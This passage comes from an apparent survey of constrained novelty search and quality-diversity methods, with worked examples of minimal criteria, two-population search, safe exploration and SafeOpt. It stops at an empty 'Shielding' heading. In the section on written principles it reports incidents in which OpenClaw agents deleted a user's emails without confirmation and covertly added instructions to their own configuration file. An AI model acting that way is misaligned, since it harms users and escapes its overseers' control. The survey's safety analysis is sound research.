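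Suppose robots A and B from the earlier invented example must stop within 10 units of the start at (0, 0). A stops 3 units away and keeps its score of 2.7, but B stops 15 units away, so its score drops from 11 to 0. A third robot, C, stops at (6, 8), exactly 10 units away, and passes. Its three nearest neighbours in the archive are about 5.4, 7 and 7.2 units away, so it scores about 6.5, more than twice as much as A. The criterion keeps B's descendants out of the search but still rewards robots for going up to the limit, where few earlier robots have stopped.

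Lehman and Stanley tested the method in two mazes. *Evolution of Swarm Robotics Systems with Novelty Search* (Gomes, Urbano and Christensen, 2013) reports that the method solved them more consistently than either plain novelty search or a search for the goal. Liapis, Yannakakis and Togelius, in *Constrained Novelty Search*, attribute the advantage to the mazes' lack of outer walls, which let plain novelty search wander off. The criterion kept the search from doing so, as outer walls would have, so in this case the constraint improved results instead of worsening them.

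Gomes and colleagues also list the method's drawbacks. The designer has to know the domain well enough to choose a criterion, and a badly chosen one can rule out whole types of solution. A very strict criterion wastes effort even after the search has found candidates that pass, because most of their mutated offspring fail. The most serious problem arises when no candidate passes. Every candidate then scores 0, however close it came to passing, so the algorithm picks parents at random.

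How often this happens depends on how rare acceptable candidates are. Liapis and colleagues generated a million random strategy-game maps in each of three sizes and found 30,000 playable small maps, 852 playable medium ones and 10 playable large ones. At those rates, the chance that a random starting population of 100 contains a playable map is about 95 per cent for small maps, 8 per cent for medium ones and 0.1 per cent for large ones. Lehman and Stanley recommended putting a candidate known to pass into the first generation, which works if the designer already has one.

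### A criterion that rises during the search

Another remedy is to begin with a criterion that everything meets and to raise it as the population improves. Gomes and colleagues call this progressive minimal criteria novelty search. It requires a fitness score, such as how well a robot performs its task, and a candidate passes if its fitness is at or above the current criterion. The criterion starts at the lowest possible fitness, usually 0. In each generation g the algorithm updates it by the rule

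mc(g) = mc(g−1) + max(0, (v(g) − mc(g−1)) × S)

Here mc(g) is the new criterion and mc(g−1) is the previous one. v(g) is the fitness below which a chosen share P of the current population falls, so it is the median when P = 0.50. S sets how quickly the criterion follows v(g).

Suppose the criterion is 0.20, the median fitness is 0.50 and S is 0.5. The criterion moves half the gap of 0.30, to 0.35. In the next generation, the median drops to 0.30. The gap is now −0.05, so the max function replaces the negative result with 0 and the criterion stays at 0.35. A candidate with a fitness of 0.33 cannot reproduce in that generation, although it is fitter than most of the population.

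When S is at most 1 and P is 0.50, an increase in the criterion never puts it above the current median, so at least half of the population passes. More than half can fail only if the population later gets worse, as in the second step of the example. The search is therefore much less likely to become random.

Gomes and colleagues tried the method on a simulated swarm of robots that share a charging station. Each robot has to recharge regularly but also make room for the others. Selecting for fitness alone came close to the maximum score in 10 of 30 runs, and in another 10 never produced a swarm in which even one robot consistently survived. Some runs settled on swarms in which one robot occupied the station until the end while the others ran out of energy. In other runs, the robots saved energy by hardly moving, which lengthened their lives slightly but kept them from finding the station.

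Plain novelty search avoided these traps, but its success depended on the behaviour descriptor. When the descriptor recorded only the number of survivors and their average energy, four or five robots survived in the best solutions. Gomes and colleagues then added the robots' movement and their distance from the station. The search found much of its novelty in new combinations of these two added features, which it could vary without keeping any robots alive. At most one robot survived in nearly all the regions it explored.

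The progressive criterion, with P at 0.50 and S at 0.25, largely fixed this. It reached significantly higher fitness than plain novelty search with four features, and did about equally well with two. It found the same broad range of behaviours as plain novelty search, but shifted effort from swarms that died to swarms that survived.

A weighted sum of novelty and fitness produced similar improvements in the same experiment. Gomes and colleagues weighted novelty at 75 per cent and fitness at 25 per cent, so low fitness reduced a candidate's score but did not stop its novelty from counting. In a later article, *PMCNS*, Gomes, Urbano and Christensen (2014) report that the progressive criterion outperformed the weighted sum across two swarm tasks. The evidence is therefore mixed on whether a minimal criterion guides the search better than a penalty for low fitness.

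Gomes, Mariano and Christensen (2014) ran a related experiment that shows where variety is lost. In *Novelty Search in Competitive Coevolution*, they evolved simulated predators and prey against each other. Their criterion was the median fitness of the current generation, so unlike the progressive version it could also fall. They divided the range of possible behaviour into regions and measured how evenly each run visited them, first over all the regions that any method reached and then over only those where some predator had done well. The table gives averages over 30 runs.

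| Selection in both populations | Best predator fitness | Best prey fitness | Coverage, all predator behaviour | Coverage, successful predator behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fitness only | 0.88 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.49 |
| Novelty only | 0.87 | 0.37 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Novelty above the median fitness | 0.91 | 0.48 | 0.59 | 0.70 |

For predators, the criterion reduced overall coverage a little and increased coverage of successful behaviour. For prey, it also reduced overall coverage to some extent, but coverage of successful behaviour stayed about the same, at 0.59 compared with 0.60. In this task, the constraint mainly removed variety in unsuccessful behaviour.

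However, a moving criterion like this works poorly as a safety limit. It admits every candidate at the start, when random candidates may be at their worst, and afterwards it compares candidates with one another. If fitness measured safety and the median candidate were dangerous, half of the population would still pass. A safety limit has to stay fixed, which brings back the problem of a population in which almost nothing passes.

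### Keeping the candidates that fail

Liapis and colleagues approached this problem by keeping the candidates that fail. Older work on constrained optimisation had given such candidates a fitness of zero, a practice known as the death penalty. Critics objected that failing candidates may carry useful genetic material, and that the best acceptable solutions often lie on the border with unacceptable ones, as with a cheap machine part that only just meets its safety threshold. A search that discards every failing candidate may also get stuck in one region of acceptable candidates because it cannot cross the unacceptable space between regions.

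Penalising candidates that fail a test is awkward in novelty search because a candidate's novelty depends on its neighbours. A failing candidate can make an acceptable one nearby look less new, so the designer would have to decide whether to reduce only the failing candidate's score or also change its distance from acceptable candidates. Liapis and colleagues avoid this choice by never comparing the two groups. They adapted an older genetic algorithm that keeps feasible candidates, which pass every test, in one population and infeasible ones in another.

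Feasible-infeasible novelty search keeps candidates that pass the test and candidates that fail it in separate populations. The algorithm selects feasible candidates for novelty, which it measures only against other feasible candidates, and infeasible ones for how close they are to passing. Parents breed only within their own population, but the algorithm tests each child and places it accordingly, so a child can join a different population from its parents. When the feasible population is the smaller of the two, it still produces half of all offspring, so that it does not remain tiny.

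Liapis and colleagues tested this on simple maps for a strategy game. Each map is a grid of passable and impassable tiles with players' bases and resources on it, and it is playable if paths connect every base to all the other bases and to all the resources. They measured the distance from feasibility as

f = u_b / (B(B − 1)) + u_r / (R × B)

where B and R are the numbers of bases and resources, u_b is the number of missing paths between bases, and u_r the number of missing paths between bases and resources. Take a map with two connected bases and four resources, one of which lies behind a wall. Neither base can reach it, so 2 of the 8 paths to resources are missing and f is 0.25. With two resources behind walls, f is 0.5. The algorithm prefers the first map as a parent because it is nearer to being playable. A playable map has an f of 0.

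The descriptor was the map itself, and the difference between two maps was the share of tiles that did not match. The experimenters ran each method 50 times, with a total population of 100 over 100 generations. They also tested a variant that searches for novelty in both populations. Playable maps are rarest among the large ones, and the results there depended on whether the algorithm mostly combined parts of two parents (crossover) or only mutated a single parent.

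| Method, large maps | Runs that found a playable map, crossover | Variety of playable maps, crossover | Runs that found a playable map, mutation only | Variety of playable maps, mutation only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain novelty search | 34 of 50 | Too few maps | 50 of 50 | Too few maps |
| Minimal criteria | 7 of 50 | 0.18 | 50 of 50 | 0.54 |
| Two populations, failures seek feasibility | 50 of 50 | 0.36 | 50 of 50 | 0.54 |
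| Two populations, failures seek novelty | 30 of 50 | 0.29 | 50 of 50 | 0.52 |

Variety here is the average share of tiles on which two playable maps in the final population differ. With crossover, the minimal criterion left the search to chance, which rarely produced a playable map. Plain novelty search found one more often but did not keep it, because its score did not reward playability, and it ended with an average of 0.1 playable maps in a population of 100. Selecting one population for feasibility led to a playable map in every run, after about 8 generations on average.

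With mutation alone, the advantage almost disappeared. All the methods found playable maps in every run, and their results were almost equally varied. The feasibility-seeking version still found a playable map first, after about 6 generations compared with 20 for the minimal criterion. Mutation makes larger changes to these maps than crossover does, so even a random search finds playable ones.

Liapis and colleagues also started every method with one hand-made playable map. With crossover on large maps, the minimal criterion then reached a variety of 0.27, compared with 0.36 and 0.43 for the two-population versions. Some of its disadvantage therefore came from eliminating the maps that failed the test, not just from a slow start. With mutation instead of crossover, it did at least as well as the others. Across all experiments, each two-population version produced significantly more variety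 than the minimal criterion in 28 of 42 comparisons. Most of the exceptions involved small populations, which may have too few members to split in two.

The minimal criterion kept the largest number of playable maps. On large maps with crossover, about 86 of 100 were playable in the few runs that found any. The two-population methods ended with fewer than 50 because they deliberately devote part of their search to maps that break the rules. Users may therefore prefer the minimal criterion if they need many acceptable products, and two populations if they need varied ones.

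Later work uses the method for other game content. *Generating Angry Birds Like Levels with Domino Effects* (2020) applies it to levels that a player can complete with a single shot. The levels met the requirements for stability and playability and were more varied than those from an earlier generator. Gallotta, Arulkumaran and Soros (2022), in *Surrogate Infeasible Fitness Acquirement FI-2Pop for Procedural Content Generation*, explicitly use failures as stepping stones, though they search for quality rather than novelty. They train a neural network to predict how good an infeasible spaceship's offspring will be, allowing for the chance that they pass, and use that prediction to choose infeasible parents. The best spaceships scored 2.97 on average, compared with 2.89 for the standard two-population method. The predictor made little difference when Gallotta and colleagues added it to a constrained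 version of MAP-Elites without changing how that algorithm picks cells.

For safety, the most important feature of these methods is that they breed from candidates known to break the rules. A designer can safely keep thousands of unplayable maps, but an unsafe program may do damage while the search is running it, and the two-population method would run many such programs and breed from them. The version that looks for novelty in both populations would be more dangerous, since half of its search would be for new ways to be unsafe. The version that seeks feasibility gathers its failures just outside the limit, so their first acceptable children are likely to lie just inside it. A designer could use that version only where the environment contains every candidate securely and where passing by a narrow margin is good enough.

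### What a criterion costs

*Say "Sul Sul!" to SimSim, A Sims-Inspired Platform for Sandbox Game AI* (Charity, Rajesh and colleagues, 2020) directly compares novelty search with and without a criterion. SimSim is a simplified version of The Sims, a game in which players furnish houses for simulated people. The search furnishes a room of 7 by 7 tiles with objects from a list of 70, and a simulated person then lives there for 100 time steps. The person has six needs (hunger, energy, social contact, fun, bladder and hygiene) and dies if hunger or energy reaches zero. A house's fitness is the sum of the six final values divided by 60, or 0 if the person dies.

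One version of the search treated any house with a fitness below 0.1 as a failure, another set the limit at 0.2, and a third had no limit. Each version ran 20 times, with 100,000 houses per run, and every run started from a room with a toilet, a bed and a fridge.

| Criterion | Novel houses in the archive | Average fitness of the final population | Best fitness |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 181 | 0.033 | 0.56 |
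| At least 0.1 | 62.8 | 0.139 | 0.57 |
| At least 0.2 | 62 | 0.162 | 0.57 |

The archive shrank by about two thirds, but the 181 houses found without the criterion include ones in which the person dies, and Charity and colleagues do not report how many of them would have passed. The average fitness gives a rough upper limit. Any house that passes the lower criterion scores at least 0.1, so if more than a third of the final population had passed, the average would have been above 0.033 even if every other house scored 0. If the archived houses passed at the same rate, at most about 60 of the 181 were acceptable, compared with 62.8 found by the search with the criterion. For the stricter criterion, the same calculation gives at most about 30, compared with 62.

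On that assumption, the criterion did not reduce the number of acceptable houses and may have increased it, because the search spent its effort among them. The assumption could be wrong, because an archive collects unusual houses over a whole run, and these may pass the test more or less often than the final population does. The count of 181 against 62 therefore does not show how much useful variety a constraint destroys. To measure that, an experimenter would have to apply the test to the unconstrained search's final archive and count the houses that passed.

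Doubling the criterion from 0.1 to 0.2 also made almost no difference to the number of houses. Results varied widely between runs, with standard deviations of about 32 and 25 houses, so a moderate effect could have gone undetected. It is also unclear how strictly the criterion excluded failing houses. The published pseudocode for the underlying novelty search picks half of the parents at random from the current population, regardless of their scores. If the versions with a criterion kept that step, some failing houses still had descendants.

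### Criteria without a novelty score

A criterion can also replace the novelty score instead of restricting it. In *Minimal Criterion Coevolution*, Brant and Stanley (2017) evolved mazes together with the agents that run through them. An agent may reproduce if it solves a maze, and a maze may reproduce if an agent solves it. A single run produced a broad range of mazes and successful paths through them. The test is clear and a computer can apply it, but each population sets the standard for the other, so what an agent has to do to pass changes as the mazes change. A safety test would need at least one of the two sides to stay fixed.

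*Genesis* (Sharma, 2026) describes an artificial-life platform of the same name, built to study evolution without any fitness function. The platform's physical rules are largely fixed. Agents survive if they can meet a metabolic cost and stay within hard limits on resources. The part of the cost that depends on genome length is 0.005 × length^1.5, which is 5 for a genome of length 100 and 40 for one of length 400. The platform adjusts how severely the constraints apply to try to keep 70 to 90 per cent of the population viable. It picks survivors by comparing their energy efficiency, success at gathering resources and stability of interactions, without adding these up into a score. It also keeps an archive of varied genomes, thins out dominant lineages, and reintroduces old genomes when novelty runs low.

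Sharma ran the system 12 times for 10,000 generations each. She counted a run as sustained if at least a tenth of the changes to the genomes typically lasted for more than 500 generations. Seven runs met this standard, which was significantly better than random search, fixed constraints, novelty search or MAP-Elites. With only 12 runs, the 95 per cent confidence interval for the success rate is 30 to 83 per cent. When she removed either the archive or the adjustment of the constraints, more than 90 per cent of runs failed.

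Her standard for open-ended growth is stricter, since it requires the agents' complexity to keep rising. No run met it. In all seven sustained runs, complexity levelled off between 140 and 155 on her scale. She then let agents change their surroundings by depositing a chemical, and compared 10 such runs with 10 in which the agents incurred the same penalty but deposited nothing. The chemical made no difference to complexity. Another version, which protects new lineages from early competition, has diverged somewhat from its control, but only in two short trials.

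Sharma suspects that fixed physical rules may be unable to support open-ended evolution, and she plans to let the rules evolve too. If she is right, that would be a problem for fixed safety constraints in general. But her experiments do not establish this. The metabolic cost rises faster than genome length, so this particular rule may itself have limited complexity, and a rule about something else might not. Letting a constraint evolve with the candidates would also remove what makes it useful for safety, because it might not stay where the designer wanted it.

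### What the test has to be like

In these experiments, fixed criteria worked well when the designers had a test that was exact, quick to compute and known beforehand. For example, a computer can determine with certainty whether a path connects two bases. *Transforming Exploratory Creativity with DeLeNoX* (Liapis, Martínez and colleagues, 2013) combines a fixed, exact test with a changing measure of novelty. Its system generates spaceships for arcade games, and a neural network repeatedly learns a new way to compare them. Throughout, a ship must form one connected shape and span at least half the height and half the width of its image. Errors in the network's comparisons can affect which ships count as novel, but they cannot let through a ship that fails this test.

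Few safety questions can be tested with an exact formula, and a learned model used instead makes mistakes that a search for novelty might find. Even an exact test may have nothing to do with safety. For example, the Darwin Gödel Machine, a coding agent that rewrites itself, adds new versions to its archive if they can still edit code, which only checks that they work.

The test must be quick because the search applies it to every candidate. A single SimSim run tested 100,000 houses. If a human reviewer needed ten minutes for each, one run would take about 2,080 eight-hour days, or eight working years. The two-population method also needs a measure of how badly each failing candidate fails. For a map, this is the number of missing paths. It is harder to measure how far software is from being safe, and a wrong measure would steer the population towards the wrong border.

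The designer must also know beforehand what to test for. Charity and colleagues ran a simple optimiser on the same houses, which kept whichever version best satisfied the simulated person's needs. In half of its final houses, a coffee maker had replaced the bed. These houses scored better than ones with a bed because coffee in SimSim restores more energy than sleep and also relieves hunger. A designer who wanted the person to sleep would have had to include that in the test before the search began.

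## Proposals to build safety into the novelty measure and the archive

Most safety requirements are harder to test than whether a path connects two bases, so Sheth and colleagues suggest other ways to constrain a search while it runs. These include novelty scores that also reflect how close a candidate comes to a safety limit, exploration that stays near behaviour known to be safe, limits on how much each product may differ from the last, and written principles that a language model checks. They call these research directions, not complete solutions, and do not specify formulas. Some versions fail even in very small examples, while experiments on walking robots have come close to making others work.

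### Novelty scores that include closeness to a safety limit

A search would calculate this kind of score after running a candidate, at the step where it now calculates novelty alone. The simplest version subtracts a fixed penalty from the novelty of any candidate that crosses the limit. A penalty that is large enough at the start may become too small later, because safe candidates become less novel as the safe region fills up.

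Suppose a robot moves along a line from 0 to 14, and stopping beyond 10 is unsafe and carries a 3-point penalty. The novelty score is the distance to the nearest robot in the archive. The search begins with robots at 0, 5 and 10, then keeps adding robots halfway between them.

| Safe positions in the archive | Best score for a safe robot | Score for a robot at 14 |
|---|---|---|
| Every 5 units | 2.5 | 4 − 3 = 1 |
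| Every 2.5 units | 1.25 | 1 |
| Every 1.25 units | 0.63 | 1 |

By the third row the unsafe robot has the highest score, although its score has not changed. A penalty of more than 4 would prevent this, because no robot can stop more than 4 units beyond the one at 10.

The designer could instead multiply novelty by a factor that falls to 0 at the limit. In the earlier example, where robots had to stop within 10 units of the start, the factor could fall from 1 to 0 over the last 5 units. Robot C, which stopped at the limit, would then drop from 6.5 to 0. A robot at (0, 8) has a novelty of 6.1, but it is 2 units from the limit, so its factor would be 0.4 and it would score 2.5, slightly less than A's 2.7. This is a minimal criterion with a gradual cutoff, and it reduces the reward for approaching the limit. It also requires a measure of distance from danger. Sheth and colleagues suggest formal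 definitions in simple domains and language-model judges in complex ones, where the judges' errors would affect the score.

*Environment Design for Reliable Shared Autonomy with Probabilistic Guarantees* already subtracts penalties in its search for workspace layouts, but from performance instead of novelty. For variety, the search sorts layouts into a grid of 400 cells by how spread out the objects are and how far their centre lies from the middle of the workspace. One penalty is meant to keep the objects within a rectangle of 55 by 90 centimetres. A computer can check this before anything moves, so a gate that rejects layouts outside the rectangle would have been just as easy to use.

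In *Safety-Aware Robot Damage Recovery Using Constrained Bayesian Optimization and Simulated Priors* (2016), Papaspyros, Chatzilygeroudis and colleagues put safety into the behaviour descriptor so that a damaged humanoid robot could learn to crawl without damaging itself further. Before any damage occurs, MAP-Elites runs in a simulation of the intact robot and collects about 1,500 ways of crawling. Four features of the descriptor record how much of the time each arm and leg touches the ground, and a fifth records the total contact force, so the archive contains both gentle and violent crawls. The violent crawls do no harm in simulation, and they show which part of the behaviour space is dangerous.

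The damaged robot then has 30 trials to find a fast crawl in this archive. For each stored behaviour, the algorithm multiplies the expected improvement in speed by the estimated probability that the force will stay within the limit, so a large enough improvement can outweigh a high risk. For example, a behaviour with an expected improvement of 0.04 metres per second and a 90 per cent chance of staying within the limit scores 0.036. A behaviour with a 20 per cent chance scores lower if its expected improvement is 0.10 (0.020), but higher if it is 0.20 (0.040).

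Papaspyros and colleagues tested four kinds of damage, with 20 runs on each of four archives. In the median run, the original method, which ignored safety, had about 29 unsafe trials out of 30. A version that treated speed and low force as two separate goals had more than 22. The safety-aware method had fewer than 10 for three kinds of damage and 14 for the fourth. The damaged robot was also simulated. They did not test the extra feature separately from the new way of choosing trials, so it is unclear how much each contributed.

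### Exploration confined to a neighbourhood of safe behaviour

Sheth and colleagues also suggest keeping exploration within a distance ε of behaviour known to be safe. The idea comes from reinforcement learning. *Safe Exploration of State and Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning* (2014) describes adding small random changes to demonstrated behaviour, and returning to the original when a risk function flags a state as unfamiliar. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016) likewise suggests learning a baseline policy from demonstrations and limiting how far exploration may depart from it.

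If a search measures distance between behaviour descriptors, it has to run a candidate or predict what it will do before it can apply this limit. It can avoid this by measuring distance between descriptions instead, such as the parameters of two controllers, but a small change in a description may cause a large change in behaviour. Lehman points out that a mutation of a safe controller is not guaranteed to be safe, and that in some robot tasks most mutations produce degenerate and possibly damaging behaviour. He suggests adapting existing methods that try to keep changes to an evolved policy small, although they were not developed for safety.

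If the neighbourhood never moves, the search eventually stops being open-ended, at least in the features that the descriptor records. Suppose the known safe behaviour is at 0 on a line, ε is 1, and the archive accepts a candidate only if it is at least 0.25 from every candidate already there. The archive can then hold at most nine candidates, at −1, −0.75 and so on up to 1. With ten features, the upper limit rises to 9¹⁰, or about 3.5 billion, so a real search might never reach it, but every candidate will still be within one unit of the starting point. Candidates can also differ without limit in features that the descriptor leaves out, and some of those differences may be harmful.

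The designer could let the neighbourhood grow by treating each accepted candidate as a new safe centre, but the search can then go anywhere in small steps. If danger begins 10 units from the start in either direction, the search can reach it in ten one-unit steps, none of which breaks the rule. Rewarding novelty speeds up this drift. A lineage that moved one unit left or right at random would take 100 steps on average to reach danger. A novelty search that always takes the permitted candidate farthest from its nearest neighbour extends the explored stretch by one unit each time, so it gets there in 10 to 19 steps, depending on how often it changes sides.

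The drift stops if a candidate must pass a check that does not depend on its distance from the others before it becomes a new centre. The check has to be accurate, and the search may already have run the candidate before the check. If ε is too large, the first step outside the safe region can be catastrophic.

### Limits on complexity and on change between generations

A complexity or novelty budget limits how complex products may become, or how much they may change from one to the next. Sheth and colleagues want such budgets mainly so that people can still understand and check the products. For example, a search over programs could compare each child with its parent and discard the child without running it if more than 20 lines have changed. Sheth and colleagues cite no experiment with this kind of budget. It loosely resembles the metabolic cost in Sharma's artificial-life platform, which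 may have limited the complexity of her agents.

A limit on how much each step can change allows the same drift as a moving neighbourhood. After 50 generations, a program may differ from its ancestor in 1,000 lines even though no child changed more than 20. A reviewer who compares each child only with its parent could approve every step without reviewing the whole program. It would be better to count all changes since the last full review and require another full review after, say, 200 lines.

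A cap on total complexity does not drift, but it makes the number of possible products finite. There are about 10³⁰ programs of 100 bits, too many for any search to exhaust, but a search capped at 100 bits could never produce a program that needs 101. Simple products can also be unsafe, since a command of a few characters can erase a disk. The cap makes products easier to review, so it offers no protection if nobody reviews them.

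### Written principles checked by a language model

Some rules should hold however much a system changes. Sheth and colleagues suggest writing them as high-level principles and having a language model judge whether each candidate complies. The archive could then admit only the candidates that the model judges compliant. A language model can read a program or a written plan before anything runs, so this check can come earlier than a test of behaviour. The check is of little use for a robot controlled by a neural network, because the network's connection strengths give few clues to what the robot will do.

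Sheth and colleagues cite work suggesting that language models can judge compliance with a policy well if they first reason through enough intermediate steps. This work supports the idea but did not test an open-ended search in which such a judge screens the archive. Sheth and colleagues also concede that principles cannot cover every unsafe behaviour.

Combining products can create violations that neither parent contained. Suppose a principle forbids deleting a file without its owner's consent. One program in the archive lists the files a user has not opened for a year, and another deletes the files the user selects. Both comply, but a child that sends the list straight to the deletion program violates the principle. The child's own code may be a single line that calls the other two, so the judge can detect the violation only if it receives the code of all three.

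Where the designer stores the principles also matters. Sheth and colleagues describe a reported incident in which an OpenClaw agent started deleting a user's emails. Its working memory had filled up, and the software that compressed it had discarded an instruction to ask for confirmation first. In another reported case, OpenClaw scheduled a nightly job that added instructions to its own configuration file, and nobody noticed the resulting change in behaviour for two weeks. A separate judge whose principles the agent cannot edit would not lose its rules in either way.

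### Selective discovery and its two benchmarks

Checking candidates before they enter the archive is too late if running one can itself cause a catastrophe. Ecoffet and colleagues use the term selective discovery for the problem of finding desirable candidates without ever evaluating catastrophic ones, such as controllers that would damage the robot. They ask how far a search can avoid dangerous areas, and what trade-offs are involved in doing so with a given level of confidence. Avoiding every catastrophe is difficult even when each evaluation carries little risk. If each evaluation has an independent 1 in 10,000 risk of catastrophe, a search with 10,000 evaluations has about a 63 per cent chance of causing at least one.

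One proposed benchmark is based on the Innovation Engine, a MAP-Elites search that evolves images for many different niches. The designer gives the search a list of desirable niches and a list of forbidden ones. The search must find high-scoring images for the desirable niches without ever finding one for a forbidden niche. The designer controls the search by choosing which niches to favour for reproduction, and similarities in meaning between niches may help. If "wolf" were forbidden, for example, the search might avoid breeding from its images of dogs. This only lowers the risk, because a mutation of some other image could still score highly as a wolf. The benchmark also tests control only where failure is harmless, since the forbidden results are just images.

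In their simpler benchmark, the goal is to discover as many new robot policies as possible without evaluating one that crashes into a wall. Lehman had suggested something similar in 2019, a maze with deep holes or fragile valuables. Plain novelty search is poorly suited to this task because it has to run a policy to find out whether it crashes, and a policy that crashes in a new place can earn a high novelty score.

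Lehman suspects that selective discovery is impossible without some human oversight. To learn what is unsafe, a search seems to need an accurate model of the world that identifies catastrophes, labelled examples of everything that can go wrong, or an overseer who blocks unsafe actions while it learns. Examples are harder to collect when the search avoids unsafe states. In a two-dimensional navigation task, *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (2019) compared learning from real and synthetic trajectories. Agents that learned only from real trajectories tended not to visit unsafe states in training, so they did not learn to recognise them and often crashed after deployment. The method that used synthetic trajectories learned to classify every unsafe state correctly without visiting any.

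A search that tries to explore everything needs such knowledge to avoid disaster. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020) shows that agents guaranteed to approach the best possible behaviour in any environment must keep exploring, and that they eventually end up destroyed or incapacitated if opportunities for destruction never run out. This theoretical result does not rule out selective discovery, because a search can give up the guarantee and leave part of the space unexplored. The paper lists alternatives including bounded exploration, copying an expert and asking for help.

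### Robots that learn to walk inside a safe area

Some constrained quality-diversity algorithms do not try to avoid unsafe evaluations. *Controllable Exploration of a Design Space via Interactive Quality Diversity* (2023) describes a variant of MAP-Elites that keeps infeasible candidates in a separate archive, as in two-population search, and so evaluates them deliberately. Robotics researchers have more reason to avoid unsafe evaluations. In *Learning to Walk Autonomously via Reset-Free Quality-Diversity*, Lim, Reichenbach and Cully (2022) gave a simulated six-legged robot a task that closely resembles the wall benchmark. The robot had to learn to walk in every direction while staying inside a safe area. They did not return it to the start between trials, so each behaviour began where the last one ended.

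Their algorithm trains a group of neural networks on the robot's past movements to predict where a new behaviour will take it. A quality-diversity search then runs entirely inside this learned model and produces a list of promising candidates. The algorithm discards those predicted to end in danger, runs the highest-ranked of the rest on the robot, updates the archive and retrains the networks. If the robot leaves the safe area anyway, exploration stops, and the algorithm chooses the already-tried behaviour predicted to improve safety most.

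The algorithm measures the safety of a position s by

ε(s) = (dist(s, Ω) − β) / (max dist − β)

where Ω is the dangerous region, β is an extra safety margin and max dist is the greatest distance from danger that the robot has encountered. The result is 0 at the edge of the margin and 1 at the safest point. The simplest rule accepts a behaviour if the predicted next position s′ has ε(s′) > 0. Another rule requires ε(s′) > ε(s) × (1 − ε(s)). A robot at 0.1 must then stay above 0.09, so it can hardly move any closer to danger, while a robot at 0.5 may go down to 0.25. Other versions also restrict the direction of movement, so that the robot heads broadly towards safety.

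Lim and colleagues compared a version that applied a direction rule and then ranked the remaining candidates by novelty with two methods that had no safety rule. The safe area was a circle with a radius of 2 metres. If a robot using a method without a safety rule went more than 50 centimetres outside the circle, the experimenters put it back at the start. The table gives averages over 10 runs of up to 10,000 evaluations.

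| Method | Steps outside the safe area | Resets to the start |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary quality-diversity search | 908 | 54 |
| Search with a learned model but no safety rule | 1,039.5 | 114 |
| Search with a learned model and the safety rule | 1.0 | 0 |

The search with the safety rule covered slightly more behaviours than the model-based search without it, probably because the danger depended on where the robot was. Walking left is dangerous beside a wall on the left but harmless elsewhere, so the algorithm can postpone that behaviour instead of giving it up. Postponing would not help with a program that does harm wherever it runs.

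Lim and colleagues also tried using safety to rank candidates, not only to exclude them. Among the rules that ignored direction, the strict ones were relatively unsafe, and only the version that included safety in the ranking was about as safe as the rules based on direction. This doesn't show that penalties are better than gates in general, because the simplest gate lets the robot walk right up to the edge, where a small prediction error takes it across, whereas the ranking rewards keeping a distance.

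In a harder test, the robot walked in a room of 4 by 4 metres with up to 15 columns. The algorithm excluded any behaviour it predicted would end in danger, then ranked the rest by safety and by how closely the neural networks' predictions of the outcome matched. Its archives were about as good and as varied as those of a rival algorithm that experimenters reset after every collision. Without resets, the rival's archives quickly got worse as experimenters added columns. The comparison did not count crashes. Lim and colleagues note that ranking by novelty might have produced slightly better archives but would have made the search less safe. The networks' predictions differ most for behaviour unlike their training data, so a search for novelty favours the candidates whose safety they predict least reliably.

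These results fall short of selective discovery in the strict sense, because the average of one step outside the area, though very low, is not zero. The algorithm also begins with random behaviours, before its model has learned anything, so it cannot screen the earliest trials. Lim and colleagues assume that the robot knows the layout of its surroundings, and they consider only the dangers of leaving the area or hitting an obstacle.

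In *Quality-Diversity Optimisation on a Physical Robot Through Dynamics-Aware and Reset-Free Learning*, Smith, Janmohamed and colleagues (2023) used the method to train a physical four-legged robot for two hours without a simulator. A motion-capture system tracked the robot's position, and when it walked out of the safe zone, the recovery policy brought it back. This is enough where crossing the boundary does no damage, but not where the robot could fall down a stairwell and be unable to return.

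### Confidence bounds and the assumption of smoothness

The learned model in these experiments gives no guarantee. Gaussian processes, statistical models that estimate an unknown function together with the uncertainty at each point, can support a stronger rule. Sheth and colleagues suggest using confidence bounds from such models to reject or penalise unsafe candidates. Kim, Allmendinger and López-Ibáñez (2022), in *Are Evolutionary Algorithms Safe Optimizers?*, explain how an algorithm called SafeOpt does this. It starts from at least one candidate known to be safe and accepts a new candidate x if

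l(xˢ) − L × d(xˢ, x) ≥ h

for some candidate xˢ already in the safe set. Here l(xˢ) is the lower confidence bound on the safety level of xˢ, d is the distance between the two candidates, h is the lowest acceptable level, and L is the most that the safety level can change per unit of distance.

Suppose the minimum safe level, h, is 5, the assumed maximum change in safety level per unit of distance, L, is 1.5, and a candidate at 0 has a level of at least 8. Every candidate within 2 units is then safe to try. If the one at 2 has a level of at least 6.5, it extends the safe set by another unit. If its level is only 5, it adds nothing. The safe set can grow without crossing the limit because each step becomes shorter as the safety margin shrinks. The guarantee fails if L is too low. If the level can change by 3 per unit, the candidate at 2 may have a level of only 2, and SafeOpt will have classified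 it as safe.

Kim and colleagues call it a strong assumption that L is known. In their tests, they set L to the steepest slope anywhere in the search space, which a real experimenter would not know. On a function with four peaks, the steepest slopes lay near the outer edge, far from the safe regions. This made SafeOpt so cautious that it barely improved on its starting candidates. A modified version drops L and relies on the Gaussian process alone. On a simpler function with one peak, it found better solutions than SafeOpt but tried more unsafe candidates.

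An older rule for evolutionary algorithms needs no such constant. It rejects a new candidate if the nearest one evaluated so far was unsafe. Novelty search already finds nearest neighbours, so the rule would be easy to add, although the rule compares candidates' descriptions instead of their behaviour. But if the search starts only from safe candidates, the rule cannot reject anything until after the first unsafe evaluation. When Kim and colleagues stopped each run at its first unsafe evaluation, the rule did very badly on the function with four peaks because that evaluation came early.

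Rules that expand outwards from known safe candidates also have trouble crossing a dangerous gap. Kim and colleagues started some runs near a peak whose safe region was not connected to the one around the best solution, and none of the algorithms reached that solution. Their experiments searched for a maximum, with two parameters and 100 evaluations per run, so the numbers do not carry over directly to novelty search. Even so, a novelty search that chose the most novel candidate from the safe set would be unable to reach any stepping stones on the far side of such a gap.

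Carrying the rule over also requires a distance that the search can calculate before it runs a candidate, and safety must change gradually with that distance. This is plausible for the speed of a motor but not for program code, where changing one character can turn a command that keeps files into one that deletes them. The number of parameters is also a practical limit, because SafeOpt usually checks a grid of candidates. With 500 values for each parameter, the grid has 250,000 points for two parameters and about 10²⁷ for ten.

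### Shielding

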